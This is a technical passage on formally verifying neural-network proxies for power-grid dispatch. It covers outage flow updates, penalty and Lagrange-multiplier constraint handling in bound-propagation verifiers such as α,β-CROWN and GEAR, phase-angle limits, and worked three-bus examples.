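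The drawback is that a grid with m lines has about m² flows to calculate, one for each line under each outage. Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, built such a layer for a grid with 8,316 buses, 11,972 lines and 6,289 outages, or about 75 million flows. To save memory, they stored two vectors for each outage instead of a whole matrix, and they calculated the flows for all the outages at once instead of in a loop.

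The update also extends to several simultaneous outages, but the correction then requires inverting a small matrix with one row per lost line. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A network with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single outages and 499,500 possible pairs. If the operator can switch many lines freely, listing every combination is impractical, so the on/off variables have to stay.

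The same layers can represent other grid equipment. A phase-shifting transformer, which steers power by adding an adjustable angle to a line, acts in the DC model like an injection at one end of the line and an equal withdrawal at the other. Its setting can therefore be another input to the verified network, with a correction for the flow through the transformer itself.

The update fails when an outage splits the grid in two. The lost line was the only path between its ends, so its share is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Van Dijk and colleagues use the zero denominator to detect such outages. Suppose a fourth bus, with a generator producing 10 MW, connects to the ring by a single line. If that line fails, the ring is 10 MW short, and the flows depend on which generator responds or which customers lose supply. The user has to model that response separately.

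### Turning constraints into penalties

A third way to remove a constraint is to allow violations and charge for them. To minimise a cost F(x) subject to h(x) ≤ 0, one can instead minimise

F(x) + ρ·max(0, h(x))

where ρ is the price per unit of violation. For an equality h(x) = 0, the charge is ρ·|h(x)|. Both penalties consist of ReLUs, so they fit inside a network, and only limits on individual variables remain as constraints.

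Whether this changes the answer depends on the penalty price. At a load of 90 MW in the ring, the dispatch costs 1,800 + 30g₂ dollars per hour, and the direct line's overload is 10 − g₂/3 MW for g₂ up to 30. Removing 1 MW of overload means moving 3 MW to the expensive generator, which costs $90. At a penalty of $60 per MW, paying for the overload is cheaper, so the optimum is g₂ = 0, with a 10 MW overload and a total cost of $2,400. At $100 per MW, the optimum is the correct dispatch, with g₂ = 30, no overload and a cost of $2,700.

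The threshold of $90 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. More generally, Li, Grigas and Atamtürk (2023) prove in *On the Softplus Penalty for Constrained Convex Optimization* that the penalised problem's solution also solves the original problem if ρ exceeds the largest multiplier. The result requires a convex problem and a point that strictly satisfies every inequality.

Verifying a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't provide a threshold. For a ReLU network with linear constraints, a large enough ρ still exists if some permitted input satisfies the constraints, because the network has a finite number of linear pieces. Finding the threshold would require examining the multipliers on those pieces.

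For any penalty weight, the penalty is zero wherever the constraints hold, so the penalised minimum cannot be above the constrained one. If f(x) is a safety margin and the penalised minimum is at least zero, the margin is non-negative at every point that satisfies the constraints. A negative minimum is inconclusive, because it may occur at a point that violates them. This use of penalties suits only constraints that restrict the search. If the network itself must satisfy a constraint, a penalty for breaking it would raise the margin where the network fails.

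### Bounds for grids with thousands of outages

Tekeler and colleagues applied penalties to DC-OPF with N-1 security, known as security-constrained DC-OPF. They based the problem on a US government-funded competition that Holzer, Elbert and colleagues (2024) describe in *GO Competition Challenge 3*. The competition combined unit commitment over several periods with AC power flow, and modelled only active power after an outage. Tekeler and colleagues used DC power flow throughout and treated each period separately, without the constraints that link periods.

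The unknowns are the generator outputs and the flexible demands, each between fixed limits. The objective is to maximise the market surplus:

surplus = value of demand served − generation cost − penalty for power imbalance − penalty for overloads

The overload penalty covers every line in normal operation and after every listed outage. The competition's formulation has an extra variable for the size of each violation. Since every violation costs money, an optimal solution makes these variables as small as possible, so a formula such as max(0, |flow| − limit) can replace each one exactly. Tekeler and colleagues also wrote the piecewise linear cost curves with ReLUs. This leaves one large function whose inputs are constrained only by lower and upper bounds.

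They then computed an upper bound on the surplus using interval arithmetic in the α,β-CROWN software. They tested 275 instances, 25 for each of 11 grid sizes from 3 to 8,316 buses. They could compare the results with Gurobi's only on the five smallest sizes, up to 617 buses, because Gurobi ran into memory limits on larger cases with all their outages.

| Grids | Distance of the bound from the optimum | Computing time |
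|---|---|---|
| 3 to 73 buses | mean below 3.98% at every size | bound 2 to 11 times faster than Gurobi's solution on average |
| 617 buses, 562 outages | mean below 3.98%, maximum 22.56% | about 15,000 times faster on average, at most 32,190 times |
| 1,576 to 8,316 buses | no optimum to compare with | mean of up to 23.8 s per period, on an NVIDIA H200 GPU |

The speedups are ratios of the time taken to find a full solution, which also provides a dispatch, to the time taken to compute only a bound. Nobody knows how tight the bounds are for power systems with more than 617 buses, where the method would be most useful.

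The small average gaps may also be largely due to the objective. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. Suppose the load in the ring can vary between 60 and 90 MW and is worth $100 per MWh, and each generator can produce between 0 and 90 MW. The upper bound combines the full value of serving 90 MW with zero generation cost and zero penalties, for a total of $9,000 per hour, although no dispatch can serve load without generating power. If outages are ignored and penalties are high enough to prevent violations, the true optimum is $6,300 per hour, so the gap is 43%. If the load is worth $1,000 per MWh, the bound is still $2,700 too high, but the gap is only 3.1%. Tekeler and colleagues report gaps only as a share of the total surplus, so it is unclear how much the bounds reflect the network constraints.

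They propose using the upper bound for screening. If it is negative, no dispatch can give a positive surplus, so there is no need to run a solver. The bound was negative for at least one period in 89 of the 275 instances, and those 89 all had 1,576 buses or more. A negative surplus may only mean that costs exceed the value of the demand, so it does not prove that the limits are impossible to meet. The bound is for the penalised problem. It also holds if the limits are strict, since a dispatch that meets them incurs no penalty, but it may then be looser than the reported gaps suggest.

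The ReLUs in Tekeler and colleagues' function represent costs and violations, and its weights come from the grid, so they did not verify a trained network. A user could place a proxy in front of the function, so that the box contains loads and the proxy supplies the dispatch. The user would then need to find how low the surplus can fall, which requires upper bounds on the penalties. Interval arithmetic could make these bounds extremely loose, because it would add up the worst overload on each of millions of flows as if they could all occur under the same loads.

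Linear bounds can use the penalties better. Zhou and colleagues give the example of minimising x between 0 and 1 subject to x ≥ 1/2. If the verifier ignores the constraint, any box that contains 0 has a lower bound of 0, and no amount of splitting changes that. Now add the penalty 2·max(0, 1/2 − x). Interval arithmetic over the whole box still gives 0, because the lowest x and the lowest penalty are both zero. Bound propagation instead replaces the ReLU with a line of slope α below it:

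x + 2α(1/2 − x)

With α = 1/2, this equals 1/2 for every x, which is the correct minimum. The slope and the penalty together give constraint violations a weight of 1. A verifier can also set that weight directly, without adding a penalty neuron.

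## Keeping linear constraints with Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier directly sets the weight on a constraint, as β does for each neuron split in α,β-CROWN. In 2023, Chevalier and colleagues gave every linear grid constraint its own multiplier. In principle, this lets a bound-propagation verifier handle power balance and line equations without reformulating them, including those that a user cannot build into the neural network.

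### From constraints to a single formula

Their starting point is the problem

minimise cᵀz, subject to y = NN(x), Ay = z and Bz ≤ h

The inputs x lie in a box, and y holds the network's outputs. The matrix A turns the outputs into grid quantities z, such as line flows. The vector c selects the quantity to bound, and B and h define the limits. The same steps work for other linear constraints, including those on the inputs or on auxiliary variables such as phase angles.

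1. Multiply each equality by a multiplier λ of either sign and each inequality by a multiplier μ that is zero or positive, and add the results to the objective: cᵀz + λᵀ(Ay − z) + μᵀ(Bz − h).
2. Collect the terms in y and z: λᵀAy + (c + Bᵀμ − λ)ᵀz − μᵀh.
3. Only λᵀAy involves the network, and λᵀA is just a row of weights on its outputs. Start the backward pass from these weights and carry them to the inputs, replacing neurons with lines on the way. The result is a linear lower bound, aᵀx + k.
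4. The whole expression is now linear in x and z. If both lie in boxes with centres mₓ and m_z and half-widths rₓ and r_z, its minimum has the usual closed form:

bound = k − μᵀh + (aᵀmₓ − |a|ᵀrₓ) + (qᵀm_z − |q|ᵀr_z), where q = c + Bᵀμ − λ

5. Improve λ and μ by gradient steps, together with the slopes α and the split multipliers β. Reset any negative μ to zero after each step.

Step 3 is easy to implement incorrectly because the 2023 derivation writes the network's linear bound as a function of β alone and then multiplies it by λᵀA. Taken literally, this could multiply a lower bound by a negative number, which turns it into an upper bound. The weights λᵀA have to enter at the start of the backward pass, because their signs determine whether each neuron needs a linear lower or upper bound. The pass must therefore run again whenever λ changes.

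Zhou and colleagues avoid the repeated passes in GEAR, their solver for general nonlinear problems. They compute and store one linear lower bound for each constraint function, then combine these bounds using non-negative multipliers. An equality becomes two inequalities, each with its own stored bound. Each gradient step then needs much less computation, but the result can be weaker. Suppose two outputs both equal max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1, and a constraint involves their difference. Carrying the difference back through the network cancels the neuron and gives a lower bound of exactly zero. Bounding the two outputs separately and then subtracting gives a lower bound of −0.5 at best.

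### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

The argument for β also applies here. At any point that satisfies the constraints, Bz − h is zero or negative, so the μ term cannot be positive, and Ay − z is zero, so the λ term is zero. The new objective is therefore never above the old one at these points, and its minimum over the box is a valid lower bound for every λ and every non-negative μ.

That argument assumes exact arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues note that a computed bound needs an allowance for rounding errors, and that a constraint needs one too before it is used to shrink a range. Grid models can mix line constants in the thousands with angles of a few hundredths of a radian, so an implementation should not treat a bound barely above zero as a proof.

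As with penalties, multipliers suit only constraints that restrict the search, not those that the network itself must satisfy.

### Gradient steps on a balanced grid

The reserve surrogate for two generators was f = 0.75 + max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂), with power balance requiring x₁ + x₂ = 0. With α = 0, bound propagation gives f ≥ −0.25 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. Adding λ(x₁ + x₂) turns this into

−0.25 + (λ − 0.5)(x₁ + x₂)

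whose minimum over the box is −0.25 − 2|λ − 0.5|.

At λ = 0, the bound is −1.25, and the minimum is at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. The slope of the bound with respect to λ is the constraint's mismatch at that corner, which is 2, or 20 MW of surplus generation. A gradient step therefore changes λ to penalise the mismatch at the current minimum more heavily. With a step size of 0.1, λ moves to 0.2 and then 0.4, and the bound rises to −0.85 and then −0.45. The next step overshoots to 0.6, where the minimum moves to the opposite corner and the mismatch becomes −2, so λ returns to 0.4. With the step size halved, the next step moves λ to 0.5 and raises the bound to −0.25.

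This zigzag is normal because the bound has a kink at its peak. A verifier should keep the best value it has seen, since the latest one may be worse. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with plain projected gradient steps, the remaining error is at most proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps, so halving this limit takes four times as many steps. The proof does not cover Adam, the adaptive gradient method that both Zhou's and Chevalier's teams use. Adam can stop far from the best multipliers, so GEAR also tries candidate multipliers from a linear programming method that runs on a GPU.

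The true minimum at balanced points is 0.75. The remaining error comes from the verifier's range of −2 to 2 for neuron 2's input, which multipliers can also tighten. The verifier can bound this input from below by minimising x₁ + x₂ + λ(x₁ + x₂). With λ = −1 this expression is zero everywhere, and the same multiplier gives an upper bound of zero. The neuron then contributes nothing, and the bound on f becomes 0.75 without any splitting.

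Chevalier and colleagues' formula applies the grid multipliers only to the final bound. GEAR also tightens the ranges of intermediate quantities, using separate multipliers for each. For a grid, where power balance rules out most of the box, tightening these ranges may matter as much as tightening the final bound.

### Excluding loads that the grid cannot serve

A constraint that adds variables shows what the method can do beyond building equations into the network. The three-bus ring can deliver at most 100 MW. If the load range runs from 60 to 110 MW, even the correct proxy, g₂ = max(0, 2d − 150), overloads the line from bus 2 to bus 3 by 10 MW at the top of the range. The remedy was a filter: a second dispatch g′, independent of the network, that must serve the load within every limit. Here the filter needs three constraints:

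- power balance: d − g₁′ − g₂′ = 0
- the limit on the direct line: (2g₁′ + g₂′)/3 − 50 ≤ 0
- the limit on the line from bus 2 to bus 3: (g₁′ + 2g₂′)/3 − 50 ≤ 0

If all three constraints have the same positive multiplier, w, the terms in g₁′ and g₂′ cancel, leaving w(d − 100). This combines three constraints on an unknown dispatch into a single 100 MW limit on the load, so the ring's capacity doesn't have to be calculated in advance.

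Over the full load range, the neuron's input runs from −30 to 70, so the linear upper bound on its output is 1.4d − 84, and the power line's margin is at least 78 − 0.8d. This lower bound falls to −10 MW at a load of 110 MW. Adding w(d − 100) with w = 0.8 makes it −2 MW at every load, which is still inconclusive, but splitting the neuron into its on and off cases completes the proof. With the neuron on, the margin is exactly 100 − d, and w = 1 raises the bound to zero. With the neuron off, the margin is 50 − d/3, which is at least 13.3 MW up to a load of 110 MW. The correct proxy therefore passes for every load that the ring can serve.

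### What the multipliers lose

Chevalier and colleagues write that "no relaxation has occurred through dualizing", so the problem with multipliers has the same minimum as the original, and that the only loss comes later, when the verifier replaces neurons with lines. The two minimums are equal for linear programs but not, in general, for problems that contain a neural network.

Consider a margin of 0.5 − |x| for x between −1 and 1, with the constraint x = 0. Two ReLUs can compute |x| exactly. The constraint leaves one permitted point, so the true minimum is 0.5. With a multiplier, the objective becomes

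0.5 − |x| + λx

Its value is −0.5 + λ at x = 1 and −0.5 − λ at x = −1. One of these is always −0.5 or lower, so the best possible bound is −0.5, at λ = 0. Every neuron is exact here, so the loss of 1.0, called a *duality gap*, comes entirely from moving the constraint into the objective.

To close the gap, the multiplier would have to rule out both x = −1 and x = 1 at once. However, a positive λ penalises x = 1 but favours x = −1, and a negative λ does the opposite. The multiplier bound therefore enforces the constraint only on average. For example, an equal mixture of x = −1 and x = 1 has an average of zero and a margin of −0.5. Similarly, in a grid, a load pattern with surplus generation and another with a shortage can balance on average, although neither can occur by itself.

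Splitting at x = 0 removes the conflict because each half can have its own multiplier:

| Range of x | Objective with multiplier | Best λ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 − \|x\| + λx | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.5 + (1 + λ)x | −1 or below | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 + (λ − 1)x | 1 or above | 0.5 |

Both halves recover the true minimum. In this small case, tightening the neurons' ranges would also have worked, because the constraint fixes their inputs at zero. Most constraints leave a neuron's range covering both its on and off states, which makes splitting unavoidable.

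The gap is always zero once every neuron in a case is fixed as on or off and every 0/1 variable in the grid model is fixed too. The remaining problem is a linear program, for which the best multipliers give the true minimum, provided that some point satisfies the constraints. The gap is also zero without splitting if the margin is a convex function of the inputs and the constraints are linear in them. With a margin of 0.5 + |x|, for example, λ = 0 already gives 0.5. For other problems, the bound is exact if the point that minimises the objective with multipliers satisfies all the constraints and every inequality with a positive μ holds with equality there.

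If the verifier has replaced some neurons with lines, the best multipliers give only the minimum of that relaxed problem. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about GEAR. If a case's bound is still below zero at its best multipliers, more gradient steps therefore cannot verify it, and the verifier has to split the case or tighten its ranges.

Chevalier and colleagues present their final formula only as a lower bound, so the duality gap does not undermine it. However, a root bound below zero may result from the duality gap as well as from loose bounding lines, and a complete verifier needs branching for both reasons.

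When constraints contradict each other, the bound can grow without limit. For example, if a network predicts a total of 88 MW for a fixed load of 90 MW, the power balance term is −2λ, and the bound keeps rising as λ becomes more negative. The verifier can then discard the case, as it does with contradictory neuron splits. But if the whole problem is contradictory by mistake, the run looks like an ordinary, fast proof, so the earlier checks for constraints with no solution are especially important here.

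### Limits on phase angles

The closed form in step 4 needs lower and upper bounds on z as well as on x. Some auxiliary variables already have them. A line status lies between 0 and 1, and the filter's dispatch g′ lies within the generators' limits. Phase angles have no such bounds, so the user has to find them.

The cost of loose limits is easiest to see in the ring, with both generators producing 45 MW for a load of 90 MW. The direct line carries 45 MW, so its margin is 5 MW. Written with phase angles and with multipliers on power balance at buses 1 and 2, the margin is

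50 − 1,000θ₁ + λ₁(2,000θ₁ − 1,000θ₂ − 45) + λ₂(2,000θ₂ − 1,000θ₁ − 45)

Both angles cancel when λ₁ = 2/3 and λ₂ = 1/3, and the bound is then exactly 5 MW, regardless of the angle limits. These multipliers are the line's power transfer distribution factors. For a fixed set of lines, the best multipliers thus give the same result as eliminating the angles by hand, and the distribution factors are a good starting point for the gradient steps.

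Suppose the search has reached λ₁ = 0.65 instead of 0.667. The angle terms no longer cancel, leaving −33.3θ₁ + 16.7θ₂. With angle limits of ±0.1 radians, these terms lower the bound by 5 MW to 0.75 MW, which still proves the line safe. With limits of ±1 radian, they lower it by 50 MW to −44.25 MW. The bound remains valid with loose limits, but they magnify the effect of every error in the multipliers, so the gradient steps have to get much closer to the best values before the proof succeeds.

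Limits that are too tight make the proof worthless. The largest angles often occur after an outage, as the ring shows when the two generators together produce at most 90 MW:

| Line lost | θ₁ in radians | Largest possible θ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2g₁ + g₂)/3,000 | 0.06 |
| 1–2 | g₁/1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1–3 | (2g₁ + g₂)/1,000 | 0.18 |
| 2–3 | (g₁ + g₂)/1,000 | 0.09 |

A user who calculated the limit from the intact grid would set it at 0.06. In the earlier example where bus 1 alone supplies a load of 60 MW, losing the direct line overloads the other two and raises θ₁ to 0.12. The limit of 0.06 would exclude this outage from the search, so the network could pass verification.

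Valid limits on the angles follow from the relation between injections and angles that Tekeler and colleagues use to calculate flows. Ordinary bound propagation first gives bounds on the network's predicted generator outputs. The generators' ratings can't serve as these bounds, because a faulty proxy may exceed them. Combining the bounds with the load range gives a range for the injection at each bus. Multiplying the injections by the inverse of the matrix B, using interval arithmetic, then gives a range for every angle. The limits for each angle are the widest range found by repeating this calculation with the updated inverse for each outage. Two small linear programs per angle can give tighter limits by enforcing power balance. In the ring after the loss of line 1–3, with each generator between 0 and 90 MW, interval arithmetic allows θ₁ to reach 0.27, while enforcing power balance reduces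 this to 0.18.

If lines can switch in too many combinations to list, a cruder limit can be used. In the DC model, power always flows from a larger angle to a smaller one, so it cannot circulate, and no line can carry more than the total power injected. The angle difference across a line is then at most that total divided by the line's constant b. Adding these differences along the longest possible path to the reference bus gives a limit that holds for every combination that leaves the grid connected. In the ring, this limit is 2 × 90/1,000 = 0.18, as before, but it will be far looser on a grid with long paths.

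Many grid models also limit the angle difference across each line. The neural network might cause the grid to violate these operating limits, so they should be treated as margins, not used to define the box.

### The 4-bus test

Chevalier and colleagues tested the formula on Problem 2, using a grid with four buses and four lines. They trained a two-layer network with four ReLUs on 1,000 N-1 secure dispatches and verified it over loads from 0 to 0.1 per unit, a range narrow enough for some cases to pass without branching. They then scaled the line limits to six levels.

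For each level, Gurobi first solved the full mixed-integer program to find the true worst margin. Relaxing all the 0/1 variables then gave the *root relaxation*, which is the problem at the start of branch and bound, before any splitting. Gurobi solved this relaxation, and projected Adam steps on the multipliers solved it again using the new formula.

| Line limits | True result | Root relaxation |
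|---|---|---|
| four levels, from 0.75 to 1.5 times nominal | safe | inconclusive |
| fifth level | safe | certified after about 115 steps |
| sixth level | safe | certified after about 50 steps |

In all six tests, the Adam steps converged towards Gurobi's value for the root relaxation, which is good evidence that the formula is correct. The network was safe at every level, but the relaxation was so weak that its bound proved this at only two.

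The 0/1 variables that select the worst limit may explain much of this weakness. Four lines have eight limits, and the selectors must add up to seven. Once relaxed, all eight can equal 7/8, which loosens every limit by 7/8 of the big-M constant, M. If all lines have the same limit F, and M is at least eight times the largest flow, the relaxed minimum is F − 7M/8 whatever the network predicts. Raising the line limits then produces a certificate without tightening the bound on the network. Chevalier and colleagues do not report M, so it is unclear how far this applies to their test. Bounding each of the eight limits as a separate problem would avoid the selectors, and a GPU could process the problems together.

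If the test used Problem 2 as written, a "safe" verdict also applies only to loads where the predicted generation exactly matches the total load.

The full mixed-integer program took 21.01 milliseconds on average, including the time to build it. One Adam step took 53.12 microseconds on a single processor thread, so about 100 steps would take 5.3 milliseconds. These times are not directly comparable, because Gurobi found the exact worst margin in all six tests, whereas the Adam steps produced a bound that settled two. A complete search would also have to split the line statuses, the selectors and the neurons. With at most one line out, eight limits and four neurons, there are up to 5 × 8 × 16 = 640 cases, though branch and bound would settle many of them in groups. The test did not include that search or use a GPU for this part, so it does not show whether the method would be faster than Gurobi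 on a large grid.

### Later implementations

Chevalier and colleagues ran the 4-bus test in separate Julia code and left changes to α,β-CROWN's source code for future work. They omitted the full conversion of Problem 2 for lack of space and said they would release the code. There appears to be no published version of α,β-CROWN with their grid multipliers, and no test of the method on a larger power system.

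Chevalier's later N-1 bounds, computed with Tekeler, use penalties instead of multipliers. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies neural networks that decide which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. It searches for the inputs that force the operator to disconnect the most customers, even after the generators respond as well as possible. The generators' response is an inner minimisation, which the paper replaces with multipliers after a convex relaxation of the AC equations. Any permitted multipliers then give a lower bound on the load loss caused by the neural network's decision.

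This allowed a search of networks with up to 9.6 million parameters on grids of up to 118 buses, and the search always found larger losses than random sampling. But it used a local solver, IPOPT, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst case, which can show that a switching network is dangerous but not that it is safe.

The published method most similar to the 2023 one is GEAR, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2026. They do not cite the earlier derivation, but their bound has the same form: linear bounds from propagation, a non-negative multiplier for each constraint, a closed-form minimum over a box, and gradient steps, all computed in batches on a GPU. They tested it on 505 nonlinear optimisation problems with a limit of 180 seconds each. Adding the multipliers and the tighter ranges to an otherwise similar version of the solver raised the number solved from 269 to 366.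 The complete solver solved 421, and Gurobi solved 401.

This is much stronger evidence than the 4-bus test that multipliers can work inside a full branch-and-bound search, although the test problems involved neither neural networks nor power grids. GEAR did less well on problems with more than 20 constraints. It solved 99 of the 175, while Gurobi solved 103, and it solved none with more than 1,000 variables. Most of its losses were on water networks and similar models with many products of variables, where Gurobi could process thousands of cases per second using exact linear programs. GEAR represents linear constraints without relaxation, and a DC grid's constraints are linear, so it may do better on grids than on those models. However, a grid model with an angle for every bus and a flow for every line reaches 1,000 variables at a few hundred buses.

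GEAR also does not accept integer variables, so to use it on Problem 2, a user would have to fix the line statuses and run it once for every outage.

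## What current verifiers accept: linear constraints on neurons, inputs and outputs

GEAR is a general optimisation solver that uses bound propagation, a technique taken from neural network verifiers. Verifiers have also gained some of the constraint handling of optimisation solvers. α,β-CROWN can now use linear constraints among neurons, on outputs and on inputs. None of these three extensions came from power-system research, but each can represent a power balance equation.

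An equality needs no special treatment because it can be written as two inequalities. For example, x₁ + x₂ = 0 is equivalent to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Each inequality gets a non-negative multiplier, and the difference between the two multipliers acts as a single multiplier that can be positive or negative. Chevalier and colleagues used a multiplier of this kind for equalities in 2023.

### Constraints among neurons

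GCP-CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2022, accepts any inequality of the form

Σᵢ (Hᵢzᵢ + Gᵢyᵢ + Qᵢaᵢ) ≤ h

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. Here zᵢ holds the inputs of the neurons in layer i, yᵢ holds their outputs, and aᵢ holds the 0/1 indicators from the mixed-integer encoding, relaxed to any value between 0 and 1. One inequality can therefore connect neurons many layers apart. The neuron splits in Wang and colleagues' method are a special case, in which one entry of H is 1 or −1 and all other coefficients are zero.

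Each inequality gets a multiplier β. The backward pass moves from the output towards the inputs and computes a weight for every neuron. At each layer, the verifier adds β times the inequality's coefficients to those weights. No neuron computes the indicators, so the verifier instead uses their coefficients to change the slope of the line that bounds the neuron's output from above. That slope can then take any value between 0 and 1 instead of the usual u/(u − l).

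Indicators matter because some of the most useful inequalities contain them. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxation of the neuron y₃ = max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 1.5) allowed an output of 0.25 where the true output is 0. The inequality y₃ ≤ y₂ − 0.5a removes this error. It holds when the neuron is off because y₃ and a are then both zero, and when the neuron is on because y₁ is at most 1.

Mixed-integer solvers find such cutting planes automatically. Zhang and colleagues ran the commercial solver CPLEX on a CPU, with its branching switched off, while α,β-CROWN searched on a GPU and added new cuts as CPLEX found them. On the 100 image-classifier properties, the combination averaged 4.07 seconds and 2,581 cases, compared with 118 seconds and 208,018 cases for bound propagation alone. It also settled the 3% of properties that bound propagation alone had left unresolved. On a harder set of 30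 properties, it verified 23, while the best tools in the 2021 competition had verified 11.

A cutting plane removes only points that the relaxation wrongly allows, whereas a power-balance constraint removes inputs that the network could receive. The bound is valid in both cases. Zhang and colleagues say that their procedure works for any constraints, but they tested only cutting planes.

The sum starts at the first hidden layer, so an equation between inputs has to go through a neuron. In the reserve surrogate,

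f = 0.75 + max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂)

the input of neuron 2 is already x₁ + x₂, so power balance becomes a constraint on that neuron. For other networks, a user can add a first-layer neuron that computes the mismatch and give it zero weight in the next layer.

As with the 2023 multipliers, the bound on f stops at −0.25 unless power balance also tightens the range of neuron 2's input.

### Output constraints that tighten earlier layers

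Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, introduced a method called INVPROP that tightens ranges in this way. They wanted to find all the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, such as the positions from which a controlled vehicle will hit an obstacle one step later. This means bounding a linear function cᵀx over the inputs whose outputs satisfy H·f(x) ≤ h. With a multiplier γ for each output constraint, the bound is

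max over γ ≥ 0 of the minimum over the box of cᵀx + γᵀ(H·f(x) − h)

The expression being minimised is the output of a network formed by adding a direct connection from the inputs to the output of the original network. Bound propagation can therefore handle it in the usual way.

Replacing cᵀx with the input of a hidden neuron gives that neuron's range under the output constraint. This range depends on both earlier and later layers, whereas in ordinary verification it depends only on earlier layers, so one forward pass is enough. INVPROP works from the last hidden layer back to the inputs, then repeats using the tighter ranges from the previous round. In one control problem, these repetitions tightened the neuron ranges by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the estimated input set by four orders of magnitude.

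For a system with two state variables, Kotha and colleagues obtained estimates 2,500 times tighter than earlier methods did, and computed them 2.5 times faster. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the estimates were 257 times tighter and computed 3.29 times faster. Output constraints also help with ordinary verification, because a proof that f is positive only has to consider inputs where f is zero or negative. This let Kotha and colleagues verify more properties on several benchmarks, including one with a network of 167,000 neurons.

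For the reserve surrogate, a user can add the mismatch x₁ + x₂ as a second output and require it to be zero. The range of neuron 2 then shrinks to zero, and the bound on f rises to 0.75, the true minimum at balanced points.

### Constraints that shrink the input box

The third extension works directly on the inputs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, offer a cheap version and a more exact one.

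The cheap version, *relaxed clipping*, replaces the input box with the smallest box that contains every point satisfying a linear constraint. For a constraint gᵀx ≤ h and an input xᵢ with a positive coefficient gᵢ, the new upper limit is

xᵢ ≤ (h − the smallest possible sum of the other terms) / gᵢ

If two generators together produce at most 90 MW and the first cannot run below 40 MW, the second can produce at most 50 MW, even if its rating is higher. After shrinking the box, the verifier recomputes neuron ranges from linear bounds it has already stored. In one example from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for propagating new bounds through the network.

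Relaxed clipping does not shrink the reserve surrogate's input box, because each input can still take any value from −1 to 1 when x₁ + x₂ = 0. Power balance constraints often leave the box unchanged, since they rule out combinations of inputs more than individual values.

*Complete clipping* keeps the constraint itself. To minimise aᵀx + c over the box subject to gᵀx ≤ h, it solves

max over β ≥ 0 of the minimum over the box of aᵀx + c + β(gᵀx − h)

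The only unknown is β, and the function of β consists of straight segments that meet where some coefficient aⱼ + βgⱼ changes sign. Sorting these points and finding the peak gives the exact answer without gradient steps. For neuron 2, this method gives a range of exactly zero, so the bound on f is again 0.75.

A verifier can also use a constraint on a later neuron. If the constraint is z ≤ 0 and bound propagation has shown that z is at least aᵀx + c, then every permitted input must satisfy aᵀx + c ≤ 0. The verifier gets such constraints from neuron splits and from the property itself, with almost no extra computation.

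When there are several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten steps, with similar accuracy. In some tests, clipping reduced the number of cases in the search by 96%. The α,β-CROWN team's entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reports reductions of more than half in both problem size and running time when verifying the stability of controllers.

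Adjusting one multiplier at a time can get stuck on grid constraints. Power balance and two line limits on a second dispatch g′ imply that the three-bus ring can serve at most 100 MW. Suppose the load box extends to 110 MW and each generator in g′ can produce up to 90 MW. If all three multipliers start at zero, changing any one alone loosens the upper bound on the load, so the method leaves the bound at 110 MW. Setting all three to 1 lowers it to 100 MW. When many grid equations are linked, it is therefore better to run gradient steps on all the multipliers together.

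### Phase angles as extra network inputs

With output constraints, the user can keep the power flow equations without eliminating the phase angles. The user makes the angles extra inputs to the network and adds fixed linear layers that calculate the mismatch at each bus. Power balance then becomes a constraint on the outputs.

In the ring, let a proxy predict g₂ from the load d, with the generator at bus 1 as the slack, so that g₁ = d − g₂. The extended network takes d, θ₁ and θ₂ and has three outputs:

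- the mismatch at bus 1: g₁ − 2,000θ₁ + 1,000θ₂
- the mismatch at bus 2: g₂ + 1,000θ₁ − 2,000θ₂
- the margin on the direct line: 50 − 1,000θ₁

Balance at bus 3 follows from the other two equations. The verifier looks for a point where both mismatches are zero and the margin is negative, and the line is safe if no such point exists. The extra layers contain no ReLUs. The construction still needs valid limits on the angles and a slack generator.

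How well this works depends on how the verifier uses the mismatches. The simplest approach is to bound each output separately and discard a box when one condition fails everywhere in it. With each generator's dispatch fixed at 45 MW, the margin is 5 MW, and boxes near the line's limit would have to be about 0.0025 radians wide before one of the mismatches ruled them out. If the angles range over ±0.1 radians, that is one-eightieth of each angle's range. Splitting two angles this finely would be manageable, but a grid has an angle for almost every bus. INVPROP instead combines the conditions using multipliers. With the line's distribution factors as multipliers, the angles again cancel, which gives the exact margin in one step. A user should therefore check that the verifier uses output constraints when it computes bounds.

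This construction does not come from a published grid study, so it has no reported timings. A close precedent is the LinearizeNN benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which uses a controller for taxiing aircraft. The property compares the controller's output with a linear function of its input. The specification format could not express this at the time, so the proposers added a direct connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer. Nine tools solved all 60 cases, but the network has only four inputs.

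### Verifiers that accept equalities by design

Some verifiers never needed such workarounds. Marabou, for example, extends the simplex method for linear programs, which works on a system of linear equations. It solves the equations first, then corrects or splits any neuron whose output does not match its input. Power balance can be added to the system as another equation, with phase angles as extra variables.

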